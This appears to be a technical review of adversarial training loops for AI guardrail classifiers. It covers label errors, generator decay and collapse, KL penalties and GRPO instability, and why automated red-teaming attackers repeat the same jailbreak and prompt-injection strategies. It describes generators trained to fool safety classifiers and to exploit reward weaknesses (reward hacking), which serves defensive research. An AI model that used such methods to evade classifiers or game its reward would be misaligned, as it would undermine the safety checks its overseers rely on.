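No one has published a measurement of how often text from a generator trained against a classifier is mislabelled. The nearest figures come from other kinds of safety data. In *Protect* (2025), a larger "teacher" model changed about 21% of the original labels in a safety training set, mostly from a violation to no violation. People didn't verify that the teacher was right each time, so this is a rate of disagreement, not of confirmed errors. CHILLGuard's panel of models disagreed with human annotators on about 14% of a sample, which is another rough guide.

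*HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with a benchmark's label, and concludes that most of the harmful prompts the classifier seemed to miss were mislabelled. The review judged the cases by the developers' own safety policy, which favours a classifier trained on that policy. Even a fair review would probably find many wrong labels among these cases, because wrong labels make up a much larger share of an accurate classifier's apparent mistakes than of the whole benchmark.

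Human checks would give the clearest measure of how many labels are wrong in a training loop. People can't check every text when a round produces millions, but a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 400 texts gives an estimate accurate to about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. At 20 seconds per text, one person could check the sample in a little over two hours. The developer could repeat this after each round, counting safe and harmful texts separately, and stop training if the share of wrong labels rises.

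People also disagree about edge cases. The *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewers had a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that their policy didn't settle. A training loop could use the same verdict and leave those texts out of the classifier's data. But if a generator keeps producing them, they may help the developer find where the safety policy is unclear.

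## What are generator decay and generator collapse?

A generator that writes mislabelled text can still write fluently, but the Apple team's generator sometimes lost that ability too, and produced rows of symbols or repeated the same few words. In a two-sentence appendix note, Ilin and colleagues name this breakdown according to its cause. They call it generator decay when the generator has moved too far from its base model, and generator collapse when it receives huge gradients. They add that collapsed and decayed generators behave the same way.

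A gradient is the correction that the training program calculates for the generator's weights from a batch of texts. Normally each correction is small, and the generator keeps almost all its abilities. A huge correction can change the weights so much in a single step that the generator no longer writes sentences.

Both failures produce the same kind of text, so a developer can't tell them apart by reading it. The developer would need the training run's records of the KL divergence between the generator and its base model, and of the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of each correction. Ilin and colleagues published neither, and they don't explain how far is "too far" or how large is "huge". They also don't report repeating the training to see whether the generator broke down every time. They observed the broken text, but the two causes are their interpretation. The causes also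 overlap, since one huge gradient can move the generator far from its base model.

### Five broken samples

The team published five samples of decayed text. One is a row of asterisks, another is almost entirely "and", "the" and quotation marks, and a third mixes hash signs with stray words such as "User", "import" and "package". The other two contain grammatical sentences written as code comments. One describes the code as a bit of a mess and a quick hack, and its last three lines are nearly identical remarks that the code is good enough for now. The other describes a placeholder for a prompt as a bit of a teaser, then a challenge, a puzzle and a mystery.

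The generator wrote all five samples in response to the instruction to write a safe prompt, but none is a usable prompt. The team published no decayed text from the instruction to write a harmful one. Ordinary language models tend to keep repeating a phrase once they have repeated it a few times, so the two samples made of sentences may be closer to the base model's normal behaviour than they look.

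Ilin and colleagues also report in the main text that "less constrained" methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, led to rapid collapse when the rewards lacked diversity. They refer readers to the appendix for examples, but they label the five samples there as decay and don't match any of them to a training method. We therefore can't tell whether GRPO, the method they finally used, ever produced text like this.

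It is also unclear how much less constrained the PPO runs were. GRPO's clipping comes from PPO, and developers often add a KL penalty to PPO as well. Ilin and colleagues don't give the settings for their PPO and REINFORCE runs.

### The earlier work that Apple cites

The Apple team cites *Fine-tuning Language Models with Generative Adversarial Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Lau and colleagues, 2023) as earlier evidence of rapid collapse. In that work, a discriminator learned to tell human-written text from generated text, and its score was the generator's reward. The paper describes both kinds of breakdown, but in separate experiments and with different explanations from Apple's.

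The decay appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write reviews with a positive or negative tone. After 10 iterations, it wrote muddled but recognisable film reviews. After 50 iterations, its output was mostly stray symbols and repetitions of "Copyright" or "Advertisements". Meanwhile, the discriminator had become very good at spotting generated text. In the version with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, the generator's reward fell to the minimum of −0.5 within 50 iterations.

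The collapse came from a different method, Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice of each token with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass from the discriminator to the generator. Trained this way, the generator repeated one token or ended its answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues attributed the collapse to a discriminator that was too strong for the generator to learn from, and abandoned the method.

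This only partly supports Apple's claim. Gumbel-Softmax is neither PPO nor REINFORCE. The GPT-2 experiment fits the claim better, because the rewards lack diversity when almost every text gets the minimum. But that generator broke down while its reward was falling. If a generator decays because it optimizes reward at the expense of normal language, its reward should rise. Ilin and colleagues don't publish reward curves, so their generator's reward could have risen or fallen as it decayed.

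PPO also worked in other experiments by the same researchers, who used it with a KL term to train two 1.4-billion-parameter models against a discriminator, for two lengths of time each. In human ratings of answers to 30 prompts, three of the four resulting models did slightly better than the models they started from.

### How a small beta favours strange text

One explanation of decay is that, without a KL penalty, training pushes the generator towards writing only the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the generator would write nothing else if training continued until its score could rise no further. This would happen even if the reward perfectly measured what the developer wanted, because any probability given to the second-best text lowers the average reward. The paper cites studies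 of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward made text less fluent or less varied.

With a KL penalty, the ideal generator keeps some of the base model's preferences:

optimal p(text) = base p(text) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text's probability under the base model is multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and, heavily, on β.

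For the log-loss reward, −log c, where c is the classifier's probability for the correct label, the multiplier is (1/c)^(1/β). Apple's system and DuoGuard both use a β of 0.01, which makes the exponent 100. A text with a c of 0.45 is only slightly harder to classify than one with a c of 0.50, but its multiplier is (0.50/0.45)^100, or about 38,000, times as large. The ratio would be 2.9 with a β of 0.1 and 1.1 with a β of 1.

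A factor that large can outweigh the base model's bias toward normal language. If each token in a 50-token string is a hundredth as likely under the base model as the tokens of an ordinary sentence of the same length, the string is 10^100 times less likely than the sentence. At a β of 0.01, the string would become as likely as the sentence if it reduced c from 0.5 to 0.05.

Under this formula, the ideal generator writes whatever texts fool the classifier most, which could be fluent edge cases rather than nonsense. But Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found it practical to train a generator to find low-quality answers that a reward model (a model that grades a chatbot's answers) scored highly, and that were unlike its training data. A guardrail classifier may have similar weaknesses, because classifiers are also unreliable on unfamiliar text.

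Apple's samples fit this explanation poorly in one respect. They answer the safe instruction, so a row of asterisks would earn a high reward only if the classifier classified it as harmful. Ilin and colleagues don't report how the classifier scored the samples. Training on the harmful instruction might also have damaged the generator's answers to the safe one, because the same weights produce both.

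*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which applies adversarial training to models that grade reasoning step by step, uses the same formula to prove that, with the KL penalty, the ideal generator gives every text some probability, provided the base model does. But that probability can be very small. In the example above, if the base model gave the two texts equal probability and could write nothing else, the easier one would keep a probability of about 0.003%, so a developer who sampled 10,000 texts would probably never see it.

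### Why real training stops short of the optimum

Published training runs are much too short to reach such extremes. Apple's team used a learning rate of one in a million for GRPO training, so each update changed the weights very little. Clipping slows the generator further. A clipping range of 0.2 would limit the change in the ratio between a favoured text and a disfavoured one to a factor of about 1.5 per round (1.2 divided by 0.8), so the ratio would take 26 rounds to reach 38,000. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce this limit, because training on one text also changes the probabilities of others.

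The factor of 38,000 also assumes that the program uses the log loss directly, but Apple's program divides the differences between rewards by the batch's standard deviation, so the multiplier changes from batch to batch. GRPO also only approximates the objective behind the formula, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

In practice, even a tiny β can stabilise training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that GRPO training of a model that answers questions about images collapsed easily without a KL penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. At the theoretical optimum, such a small β would have almost no effect, since a reward difference of 0.1 would multiply a text's relative weight by e^1000. The formula shows which way the reward pulls the generator, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular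 run will decay.

### Drift that adds up over rounds

Apple's KL penalty uses the previous round's generator as its reference, so small movements can add up. If training reached its optimum in every round, the formula would apply again each time, with the last generator in place of the base model:

p(text) after N rounds ∝ base p(text) × exp[(reward in round 1 + ... + reward in round N)/β]

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this result for a model trained in stages of increasing difficulty. A text with a 38,000-fold advantage in each of three rounds would end up with an advantage of about 50 trillion-fold.

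The model from the first section that can write only two sentences shows how the penalty misses this. Suppose the first round raises the probability of one sentence from 50% to 90%, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.37 from the base model. If the second round multiplies the odds by 9 again, the probability rises to 98.8%. The divergence is then only 0.07 from the previous round, but 0.63 from the base model. A penalty that kept the base model as its reference would have counted the full 0.63.

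In a guardrail loop, the reward for a text should fall after the classifier trains on it, so most texts wouldn't gain in every round. The exceptions would be texts that the classifier keeps getting "wrong" after retraining, including mislabelled and meaningless texts as well as real edge cases. This suggests that accumulated drift could favour the least useful texts, although nobody has measured this.

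Resetting the reference isn't always harmful. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a long training run for reasoning, the KL term gradually dominated and the updates became too small. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model so that the model could keep learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that a penalty relative to a recent copy can be enough to prevent a breakdown. In its experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were rare, and its error rate rose during training.

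*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with reducing β, which also loosens the penalty. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, resetting the reference has the same effect in round i as keeping the original reference and dividing β by i. A β of 0.01 would act like 0.005 in the second round and 0.0033 in the third. In experiments with a reward model based on human preferences, reducing β worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. The researchers suggest that a reset keeps the model close to the truly good texts that the reward model has already led it to.

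There is less reason to expect that benefit from a guardrail loop without label checks, because the previous round may have led the generator towards bad texts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns of a related risk when each round continues training the previous round's model. The model may be unable to unlearn bad behaviour, or its outputs may already be too similar for later rounds to choose between them.

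### Where huge gradients could come from

Nobody has published gradient norms from a guardrail loop, so we can only infer what caused Apple's "huge gradients". One possible cause is the reward, which is a log loss and so has no upper limit. The reward is 0.69 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, but 13.8 when that probability is one in a million. Under REINFORCE, the larger reward would make a text's gradient 20 times as large. Mislabelled texts are especially likely to receive such large rewards.

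Unusual text tends to produce larger gradients than predictable text with the same reward. When the generator samples a token, the gradient for that token's score is 1 minus the probability the generator gave it. A token with a probability of 99% therefore contributes 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% contributes 0.99.

The KL penalty can also produce huge gradients. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gave a model a reference that allowed less and less variation in its actions. As the variation approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable. The model was copying an expert's actions, not writing text, but a language model could have the same problem if its reference gave almost no probability to a token the model now uses. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference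 gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of their ratio is 18.4. Apple's β of 0.01 would reduce this to 0.18, so the reward is a more likely source of huge gradients in that system.

Apple's GRPO version removes the problem of scale by normalising the rewards in each batch. In a batch of N texts, no normalised reward can exceed the square root of N − 1. For example, if seven texts earn 0.7 and one earns 13.8, the large reward becomes 2.6 and the others become −0.4. Ilin and colleagues don't say whether the PPO and REINFORCE runs used raw rewards. If they did, this could explain why those runs collapsed sooner.

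### When the rewards are nearly equal

Raw rewards also cause trouble when they are all the same. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) describes the simplest form of REINFORCE, which multiplies each text's gradient by its reward without first subtracting an average, or baseline. Every text with a positive reward then becomes more likely just because the generator wrote it.

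Suppose a generator writes sentence A or sentence B, each half the time, and both earn a reward of 0.7. A batch of four happens to contain three As and one B. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the log odds of A by 0.175, which raises A's probability from 50% to 54%, although A is no better than B. Subtracting the average reward of 0.7 from each reward would have made the update zero.

These accidental pushes cancel out on average over many batches, but the generator still drifts. The updates also shrink as one sentence becomes dominant, so the generator can get stuck writing almost nothing else. This is a plausible explanation for Apple's remark that PPO and REINFORCE collapsed when rewards lacked diversity. It fits REINFORCE better than PPO, which normally subtracts an estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward.

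Normalisation prevents this kind of wandering but can amplify noise. It turns rewards of 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701 into about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.3 produce the same numbers, even though the classifier scored those texts much further apart.

The earlier method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) didn't have this weakness because it normalised rewards using texts from the original model, which kept the scale the same from batch to batch. If those texts had an average reward of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the four nearly equal rewards would become −0.002, 0, 0 and 0.002, and the generator would barely change.

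If all the rewards in a group of texts are equal, normalised rewards give the generator nothing to learn from. This happens often when the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. Suppose the generator fools the classifier 5% of the time and the program compares texts in groups of eight. In 66% of groups, no text succeeds and every reward is 0. If the classifier improves until the generator succeeds only 1% of the time, that share rises to 92%.

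Similar figures appear in real training runs. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined 16,882 steps of GRPO training on mathematics problems and found identical rewards in 59% of the steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training, so the model almost stopped changing.

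Exact ties should be rare in Apple's system because the classifier's loss can take any positive value. Near ties are more likely, and they could cause training to amplify noise rather than stall.

### What newer experiments show about GRPO

Some recent studies of GRPO recorded the measurements missing from Apple's paper. They trained models on mathematics or search, not on fooling a classifier, but they show how a breakdown can develop.

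*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) tracked models as they learned to answer questions with a search tool. At first, rewards rose while the probability of correct answers stayed about the same. From roughly step 60 to step 120, that probability slowly fell, although rewards kept rising and the gradient norm was stable. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and training collapsed. If a guardrail generator behaved the same way, decay and collapse would be two stages of one failure, and a developer who noticed only the exploding gradients would have missed the decay.

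*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, describes "reference drift", which closely matches Apple's definition of decay. The reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but the KL divergence from the original model keeps climbing and scores on separate test questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The guide recommends a β of at least 0.001. Apple's β was ten times that minimum, so it wasn't unusually small, although a suitable value depends on the size of the rewards.

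Chance also affects whether training collapses. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) trained a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to failed answers. With identical settings, one run stayed fairly stable and another collapsed after about step 78. If guardrail generators are equally unpredictable, luck may partly explain why Apple's team saw PPO collapse and GRPO survive.

Other studies disagree about how stable ordinary GRPO is. *Group Causal Policy Optimization for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) found that GRPO's gradient norm swung widely, but the paper was promoting its own method as a steadier alternative. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), gradient norms stayed within narrow limits for three models and two group sizes. Those models trained on school mathematics problems with fixed correct answers, but in a guardrail loop the classifier changes between rounds, so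 the same text can earn a high reward in one round and a low one in the next.

### Other failures with similar names

Several older terms describe related problems, and researchers don't always use them consistently:

| Term | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Generator decay | The generator moves too far from its base model and stops writing coherent text |
| Generator collapse | Huge gradients damage the generator, with the same result |
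| Vanishing gradients | The generator gets almost no useful correction and stops improving |
| Mode collapse | The generator writes only a few kinds of text, which may still be fluent |
| Model collapse | Models trained repeatedly on generated text lose the variety of the original data |

Vanishing gradients are a classic problem in GANs. In the original design, the generator's loss is log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that an image is real. The slope of this loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score is −D. When the discriminator classifies an image as fake with high confidence, D is close to zero, so the generator receives very little gradient when it most needs to improve. Zhang and colleagues saw their generator stop learning in this way on a question-answering task. A guardrail generator that learns from rewards doesn't receive gradients through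 the classifier, so the closest equivalent to a vanishing gradient is a batch in which all the rewards are equal.

A stalled generator would normally keep writing as well as it did before. But the GPT-2 experiment shows that broken text can also occur when the discriminator is too strong, so a developer can't assume that a generator with a weak learning signal won't decay.

Zhang and colleagues define mode collapse as always producing the same output, whether plausible or unintelligible. Under that definition, Apple's row of asterisks could count as mode collapse too. Keeping the terms separate is useful because fluent but repetitive attacks may still have correct labels and help train the classifier, whereas asterisks don't.

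Model collapse became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In model collapse, rare kinds of text gradually disappear as each new model trains on text generated by the previous one, even without an adversary or reward.

A guardrail classifier can train on a lot of generated text without suffering model collapse in this sense, because it outputs labels rather than text that the next model would train on. The generator is at greater risk. In Apple's design, generated texts that the classifier mislabels join the pool of training examples, and the program fine-tunes the generator on hard examples from that pool. If a developer repeated these steps for many rounds, the generator would increasingly train on its own writing. DuoGuard returns to its original seed examples in every round, which should limit this effect.

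## Why does a generator keep repeating the same kinds of attack?

A generator can write coherent text and still narrow to a few kinds of it. In mode collapse, it finds an attack that fools the classifier and then writes variations on it. These can be fluent and correctly labelled, so checking for broken text doesn't reveal the problem. The classifier then trains on thousands of examples that exploit one weakness and few or none that exploit its others.

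Most of the evidence comes from automated red teaming, in which researchers train a language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. The attacker learns from rewards, as a guardrail generator does, so repetition should have the same causes in both. The amount of repetition may differ, though, because the two have different tasks. The attacker tries to get the chatbot to give a bad answer, which a separate model scores, while a guardrail generator tries to fool the classifier and also has to write safe texts.

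### How one success crowds out another

Training for reward alone favours the single best text, as the previous section explained. But a generator can narrow even when several kinds of text work equally well, because a policy gradient learns only from what the generator already writes. Suppose 10% of its texts are of kind A and 1% are of kind B, and both kinds fool the classifier half the time. The other 89%, kind C, never do. In a simple model where the generator has one adjustable score for each kind, the average update is:

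push towards a kind = its share of the output × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

With a reward of 1 for each text that fools the classifier, the overall average reward is 0.055. The push is 0.0445 for A and 0.00445 for B, so A's score rises ten times as fast. By the time C has fallen to 1% of the output, A makes up 98.6% and B only 0.4%. B is now rarer than before training, although it works as well as A. The overall average reward is by then close to 0.5, so there is almost no push towards B.

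The KL penalty only partly prevents this. *PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers against defences for prompt injection, splits the penalty into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = cross-entropy(p, q) − entropy(p)

The KL divergence from the base model is a cross-entropy term minus the generator's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability, so reducing the KL divergence encourages variety. But the cross-entropy term also pulls the generator back towards the base model, which is poor at producing effective attacks. *PISmith* therefore drops the KL penalty and rewards entropy directly. Doing this in a guardrail loop without other checks is riskier, because the pull towards the base model also discourages incoherent text.

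### What a repetitive attacker leaves unrepaired

Training on a narrow set of attacks helps a little against other attacks. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) used REINFORCE to train an attacker against each of four small chatbots, then fine-tuned each chatbot to refuse 1,024 of its attacker's prompts. The six prompts they published from one of these attackers are nearly identical.

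After training on the REINFORCE attackers' prompts, the chatbots blocked almost all prompts from those attackers, up from 8%. They also blocked 63% of the prompts from more varied attackers, up from 3%, but only 45% of those from the most varied attackers, up from 11%. A developer who tests a guardrail classifier only against the generator it was trained against could similarly overestimate how well it blocks other attacks.

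### Rewarding novelty

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced this kind of attacker training, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong et al., 2024) added novelty rewards. The attacker receives a smaller reward for a prompt that resembles its earlier ones, so training favors trying a different attack after a success.

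At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, reran both methods against GPT-4 Turbo and compared them with their own. Higher diversity scores in the table mean less similar prompts:

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
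| Rewarded for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for success and novelty | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Given separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Given separate goals and several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for varying its style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

An attacker trained only to succeed did so nearly every time, while almost always writing the same thing. Adding a reward for novelty raised its diversity score from 0.02 to 0.08, but success rates then varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three training runs. When the researchers read the prompts, they still found them "fairly uniform to the human eye."

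A generator can earn a novelty reward without finding a new weakness. Beutel and colleagues found that their generator could increase diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts. When a generator is used to train a safety classifier, mislabelled or meaningless text can also count as novel, so rewarding novelty without checking labels would encourage the generator to produce varied but useless examples.

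### Setting the goals in advance

Beutel and colleagues separated choosing a goal from writing the attack. A language model first writes a long list of goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset, and gives each one a criterion that another model can check. The attacker then receives a goal and a simple example attack that probably wouldn't work, and learns to write one that does. Because the goals already vary, the attacker doesn't have to discover variety while it is being trained to maximize reward.

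The researchers multiply four scores to get the reward:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × length score

The similarity score applies only to the first attempt at each goal, keeping that attempt close to the example. On later attempts, the program instead compares the attack with earlier ones. Multiplying the scores prevents a high score on one aim from making up for a low score on another. For example, scores of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference average 0.5, but their product is only 0.09.

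The attacker could still apply one formula to every goal. To measure style separately, the program removes the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goal. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, where the first two represent the goal and the third represents the style. Two prompts with different goals and the same style might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With the goal removed, both become (0, 0, 1), and their similarity is 1. Real embeddings don't separate this neatly, so the researchers estimate the goal's part from the embeddings of the example attacks.

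The gains in the table came even though the attackers rarely met their goals. Half of the success score depended on the goal's criterion and half on a general moderation classifier, and the attackers often satisfied only the classifier. The single-attempt version met the goal's criterion 15% of the time, and the versions with several attempts met it 3% of the time.

Separate goals worked better for prompt injection, where the criterion alone determined success. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the version, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20.

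DuoGuard's seed examples play a similar role to these goals. Its generator has to write about the subject of each seed, which should make mode collapse less likely. But the filters check a variant's length and harmfulness, not its subject, so the generator could learn to turn many seeds into the same kind of text. Apple's generator is probably more at risk because it gets no seed, only the same two instructions every time.

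### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. If three texts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a GFlowNet should write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time, while a generator that maximises reward should write only the first.

The usual training loss for one text is:

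loss = [log Z + log p(text) − log R(text)]²

R is the reward, p is the probability that the generator writes the text, and Z is the total reward of all possible texts, here 2.0. For the first text, the loss is zero when p is 0.45. If p is 0.9, the loss is (log 2)², or 0.48, and training makes the text less likely even though it has the highest reward.

In red teaming, researchers usually define R as base p(text) × exp(reward/β), so that R also favours normal language. This is the previous section's formula for the ideal generator under a KL penalty, so in theory both methods should produce the same generator. A small β can therefore still make it repetitive. In practice, however, a GFlowNet can keep learning from texts it wrote much earlier, so a rare success stays useful after the generator has stopped writing it.

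GFlowNets are also hard to train, because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts and the program has to estimate Z. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing two texts at a time:

loss = [log(p₁/p₂) − log(R₁/R₂)]²

Z would be the same for both texts, so it cancels. The program also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise. To exclude gibberish, it averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens under a reference model and sets the reward to zero if the average is too low.

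The researchers sampled 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped similar successful ones together. The table shows averages over three trials:

| Training method | Groups of successful prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 92% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 4 | 37% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 94% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

PPO's 92% success rate came from only three groups of prompts. The standard GFlowNet found 18 groups, and the new version found about seven times as many without losing effectiveness.

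Much of that improvement came from the gibberish filter. In a separate test, a standard GFlowNet found 14 groups when its reward included the base model's probability for each text, and 67 when the filter replaced that term. Comparing texts in pairs then raised the number to 108, and ignoring the noisy pairs raised it to 121. With neither the probability term nor the filter, both types of GFlowNet wrote gibberish and found no successful attacks. The rise from 14 to 67 supports the concern in *PISmith* about staying too close to the base model, since a filter that only rejects very strange text leaves the generator freer to explore.

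The more varied prompts were also better training data. A chatbot fine-tuned on the standard GFlowNet's prompts still failed against 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, while one fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts failed against only 0.03% of the standard GFlowNet's. In a guardrail loop, the reward would also need to include a label check, because a GFlowNet generates texts in proportion to their rewards and would do the same with mislabelled ones.

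### Making old successes stop paying

A GFlowNet can still get stuck on the attacks that are easiest to find. Yun and colleagues published six prompts from a standard GFlowNet, and all six fall into the same category of harm. Their method, Active Attacks, removes the reward for repeating them:

1. Train the attacker against the chatbot and save its successful prompts.
2. Fine-tune the chatbot to refuse all the prompts saved so far.
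3. Reset the attacker to its original weights and delete the texts it was learning from.
4. Repeat. By default there are five rounds.
5. Train a final attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

Step 2 removes the reward for old attacks. Step 3 matters because an attacker that has spent a whole round writing one kind of prompt may rarely write anything else, even after the reward disappears.

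Chatbots fine-tuned on the resulting prompts blocked an average of 99.7% of attacks across six types of attacker, compared with 91.0% for chatbots fine-tuned on prompts from the standard GFlowNet. The extra fine-tuning added only 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. Diversity stopped increasing after about five rounds.

The paper also claims a more than 400-fold gain, which is the ratio of two attack success rates. After the chatbots were fine-tuned on the standard GFlowNet's prompts, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded. After fine-tuning on the prompts from Active Attacks, only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts did. Since 0.07% is less than one prompt in 1,024, a few more successes would change the ratio greatly, so the two percentages are more informative than the ratio.

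In the published examples, Active Attacks reached 6 of the 11 harm categories that the scoring classifier recognises, while each of the older methods stayed in one. The researchers chose one prompt from each of the six categories, so the examples don't show how evenly the attacker covers them. One of these prompts is an ordinary medical question about treating an infection, which the classifier had put under "specialized advice". A guardrail classifier that learned to flag such questions would produce more false positives. Yun and colleagues found no loss in the chatbot's general ability on six benchmarks, but none of them measures whether it refuses harmless questions.

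### Why retraining the defender may not be enough

In a guardrail loop, retraining the classifier on texts that fooled it lowers the generator's reward for writing more texts like them. This pushes the generator toward other kinds of attack, so retraining can counter mode collapse without a separate novelty reward.

An attacker can start repeating the same kinds of attack even when its opponent is also learning. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which calls its training method AdvGRPO, found that the attacker settled on a few ways to frame its requests. This may have limited what the defender learned. Training with the larger of two attackers cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, but the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0% on older jailbreak prompts unlike the training attacks.

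Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested for the same narrowing in three runs of 12 rounds. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same harmful request, and success against the original, untrained defender:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
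| Variety compared with the untrained attacker | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Success on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attackers lost more than a third of their variety as they became much more successful. Across the three runs, one broad strategy's share of successful attacks rose from 14% early in training to 63% near the end. A KL penalty relative to the base model (β = 0.005) didn't prevent this. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction, because all three runs used the same 26 test requests and Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results.

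The defender may have been learning too slowly. The attacker wrote 3,072 training attacks per round, but the defender trained on at most 64 of the successful ones. Over the three runs, the typical success rate against the current defender rose from 4% to 40%, so training did little to push the attacker away from attacks that worked. Active Attacks instead fine-tuned the chatbot on every successful prompt it had saved, and reset the attacker.

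This explanation is only an inference, since Tava had no comparison run with a frozen defender. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), lists other possible sources of the narrowing, including the judge's scoring, the selection of training examples, the attacker's updates and the diversity measure.

### Varied words, same strategy

Reinforcement learning often causes entropy collapse, in which a model puts nearly all the probability for each next token on one option. This is different from mode collapse, in which a generator keeps repeating the same kinds of attack, so keeping token-level entropy high may not prevent mode collapse.

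Suppose a generator always uses one template with ten gaps, and fills each gap with one of four synonyms at random. It can write about a million different texts (4¹⁰), and its entropy is 20 bits, yet it has only one strategy. A second generator that chooses equally among 16 strategies, with a single wording for each, has an entropy of only 4 bits, but a classifier would learn much more from it.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tried two token-level methods. An entropy bonus, adjusted during training, increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other method stabilised entropy, but the attacker kept using the same dominant strategy. The researchers conclude that the reward probably has to measure strategies directly. They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones or giving the attacker several different instructions, but they tested neither.

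### Several opponents at once

An attacker that always faces the same defender needs only one attack that works. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that writes prompt injections and trains at about the same scale as the company's production models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, a failure called mode collapse. This was also more likely when only the attacker trained.

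The team's answer was to use many defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker has to learn each one's weaknesses. To test this, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on one defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its opponent.

That result shows that the attacks vary between defenders, but the attacker could still be repeating itself against each one. Wallace and colleagues rely on their own reading of the attacks as evidence of variety against a single defender. They judged the attacks strongly diverse even within the same training scenario.

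A guardrail team could copy the idea by training several classifiers from different base models and rewarding the generator for fooling whichever one it is paired with. Training DuoGuard's classifier takes 10 of the 74 hours in a round, so two extra classifiers of similar size would make each round about 27% longer. This would help only if the classifiers had different weaknesses, and classifiers trained on the same data may share most of their weaknesses.

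### How retraining can lead to cycling

If the classifier forgets old lessons as it learns new ones, the generator can return to weaknesses that retraining had fixed. Suppose a classifier has two weaknesses, A and B, and trains only on the latest round's texts:

| | Error rate on A | Error rate on B | What the generator writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 40% | A |
| After training on A | 5% | 45% | B |
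| After training on B | 50% | 5% | A |

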